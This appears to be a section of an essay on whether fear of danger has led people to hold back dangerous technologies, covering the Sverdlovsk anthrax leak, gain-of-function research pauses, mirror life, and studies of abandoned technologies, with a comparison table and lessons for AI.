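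In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans the development and possession of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. It then secretly kept and expanded its programme for decades, as Infection Control Today recounts. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of its senior officials, moved to the United States in 1992 and later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and thought the Americans were hiding their work more carefully. Sakharov thought Stalin's government would have taken American restraint over the hydrogen bomb in much the same way.

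In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but they relied mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the US government consulted, doubted that the evidence supported a leak.

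In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Meselson got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team interviewed relatives, read gravestones and used pathologists' private notes. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where 66 victims had probably been in the first week of April. Sixty of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. Some victims were army reservists who had come to the area only for daytime classes that began on 2 April. Between their arrival and the first illness, the wind blew along the line only on 2 April.

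The official list of the dead had 68 names. Meselson and colleagues removed three people whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man, for a total of 66. They also identified 11 survivors.

The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is the best test in this history of whether an accident restrains the people who caused it. The Soviet Union's own weapon killed dozens of its citizens, and the programme continued. However, the country's leaders were in no danger, and the outbreak ended by itself because anthrax does not spread between people. Secrecy also protected them from the kind of public anger that followed the sheep deaths in Utah. A disaster that threatened the leaders personally might have had more effect, but the leak is evidence against the hope that a smaller accident will be enough to restrain those responsible.

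It also shows how hard it was to catch cheating. Meselson needed 13 years, a change of government and the help of bereaved families to establish what had happened in one week.

### Making germs more dangerous in order to study them

Some researchers deliberately alter germs so that they spread more easily or cause worse disease. This work, called gain-of-function research, is meant to prevent pandemics and can help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature or design a vaccine, but it could also start a pandemic.

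In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers announced in January 2012 that they would pause such work for 60 days, and the pause ended up lasting a year. Both teams had already finished the experiments that caused the outcry, and both published their results during the pause. The researchers put off some follow-up work.

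The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a case-by-case review.

Policy became much stricter after Donald Trump returned to office. In May 2025 he ordered agencies to suspend funding for gain-of-function research they considered dangerous. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned all federal funding for such research, wherever it takes place. The ban covers seven kinds of result, such as making a germ spread more easily, helping it evade a vaccine or recreating an extinct germ, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent panel must review research that might come close to producing such a result. A scientist who produces one by accident must stop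 at once and report it within 24 hours.

The ban does not cover privately funded research, although the government says it will look for ways to regulate that too. It also does not prohibit scientists from designing new germs on a computer, unless they work with a country or institution the government considers a threat.

The suspensions affected some research with little obvious connection to pandemics. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky research, said the new policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's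 *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the main American society of microbiologists complained that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

Fear of dangerous research clearly delayed it here, but those who were afraid were mostly not the ones doing the research. Politicians who blame a laboratory for COVID-19 have little to lose by stopping a tuberculosis project in someone else's laboratory. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes a similar imbalance among regulators, who are blamed if they approve something harmful but hardly blamed if they block something useful. The episode is good evidence that one powerful funder can quickly halt a line of work, but much weaker evidence that researchers or companies will halt their own.

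### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite versions. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these reversed molecules. Immune systems might miss it because they detect germs partly by the shapes of their molecules. Viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect it, and many antibiotics would not work on it.

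In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. They included two Nobel laureates and some of the researchers who had been working towards the technology. Two of the 38 estimate in Think Global Health that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars.

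Nobody has built a mirror organism yet. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board said that laboratories had already made several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material, according to BBC Science Focus. The board expected further progress to make the work cheaper and therefore accessible to more people. A footnote in the American funding ban of July 2026 includes the creation of mirror organisms. As of September, no government had made creating them illegal. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life, which might one day help to enforce a ban.

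The remaining disagreement is about where research towards mirror organisms should stop. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says in *Risky Business* that building a complete mirror organism has no practical benefit. Single mirror molecules are useful, however, because the body breaks them down slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. Ting Zhu, who makes such molecules at Westlake University in China, says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Those who want to stop sooner can reply that making each useful part also brings scientists closer to building a complete organism.

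Mirror life is the purest example of scientists restraining themselves because they feared what they might make. They identified the danger, and some of them gave up trying to make a living mirror cell after years of work. But they stopped at least a decade before anyone could have made one, when it had no known use and no rival was trying to make one first. Restraint will be harder if a company finds that its best new drug requires one of the steps towards such a cell.

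### Looking for technologies that nobody built

These cases are famous, and famous cases may mislead. Two research projects have looked for others more systematically.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, who studies law and technology, describes some of the cases of technological restraint he has collected. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In an online comment, Maas said he had listed about 160 candidate cases but that many needed much more work.

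Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because unbuilt weapons are easy to forget, and because people tend to assume such weapons would never have worked. This is a fair warning, but researchers who look for restraint can also overestimate it. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries would explain it at least as well. By his own account, only a few of the cases seem to reflect real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure. Cost, bureaucratic quarrels and political upheaval explain many of the others.

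AI Impacts, a research group, has studied fewer cases in more detail. It looked for technologies that would have been very valuable and that people still avoided or delayed:

- **Geoengineering**, which would cool the planet by, for example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
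- **Nuclear power**, which Italy banned and which American safety rules have made about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials**, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month.

In all three cases, social disapproval mattered a great deal, especially when regulators could enforce it. AI Impacts' main doubt about its findings is whether anyone was really tempted. The world might gain trillions of dollars from geoengineering, but no company could collect that money, whereas AI companies expect to collect much of the value of AI themselves. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* mentions biological weapons only in a list of plausible cases that the organization has not investigated.

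Maas and AI Impacts both give reasons to expect less restraint over AI. Maas finds that one-sided restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought in 2022 that AI mostly lacked these features. AI Impacts adds that the harm from most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built. Stopping half of all nuclear power plants avoids about half of the waste, but a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

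### The cases side by side

The last column of this table records whether anyone held back, for whatever reason.

| Case | Rivalry | Cost of waiting | Could rivals check? | Who could build it | Could an accident hit the builder? | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Germany, then others | Seemed enormous | No | Very few states | Only if the air ignited | No |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Soviet Union | Disputed | Yes, once a rival tested one | Two states | Unlikely | No |
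| US biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet Union | Low | No | Several states | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | United States | Probably low | No | Several states | Yes, and one did | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | None known | Seven months of some experiments | Partly, through publications | A few laboratories | Yes | Yes |
| Pathogen research since 2012 | Between scientists | Disputed | Partly, through funders | Many laboratories | Yes | Partial |
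| Mirror life since 2024 | None known | Very low so far | Partly | No one yet | Yes | So far |

Of the factors in the table, having little to lose by waiting was most consistently associated with restraint. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 because it could do without them, even though it had a serious rival that it had no way to inspect. A lack of rivalry also helped the biologists of 1974 and the scientists who warned about mirror life, who did not have to consider what an enemy would do while they waited.

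Danger to the builder explains much less of the difference between the cases. It was present in all the biological ones, including the Soviet programme, which continued after killing Soviet citizens. Having few capable states did not guarantee restraint either, since very few could build the bombs, yet they were built. Stopping did not require reliable inspections, but the lack of them allowed the Soviet Union to cheat and gave its officials no reason to believe that the Americans had stopped.

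Having little to lose by waiting was not enough to make a state hold back. The Soviet Union had its own nuclear weapons, so in principle it could have given up biological weapons with as little loss as the United States did. It kept them instead, perhaps because its officials assumed the Americans were lying, or because nobody outside a small circle could object.

Seven cases are too few to show which of these conditions caused restraint, particularly as several tend to occur together. Mirror life has no rival, no market and no one able to build it, so any of the three could explain why scientists have held back. The choice of cases and the judgement of how much would have been lost by waiting also depend on hindsight. It is easy to conclude that little was lost when someone waited and nothing bad happened. If York is right that the United States could safely have delayed the hydrogen bomb,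 little would have been lost by waiting in 1950 either, but Truman decided against it.
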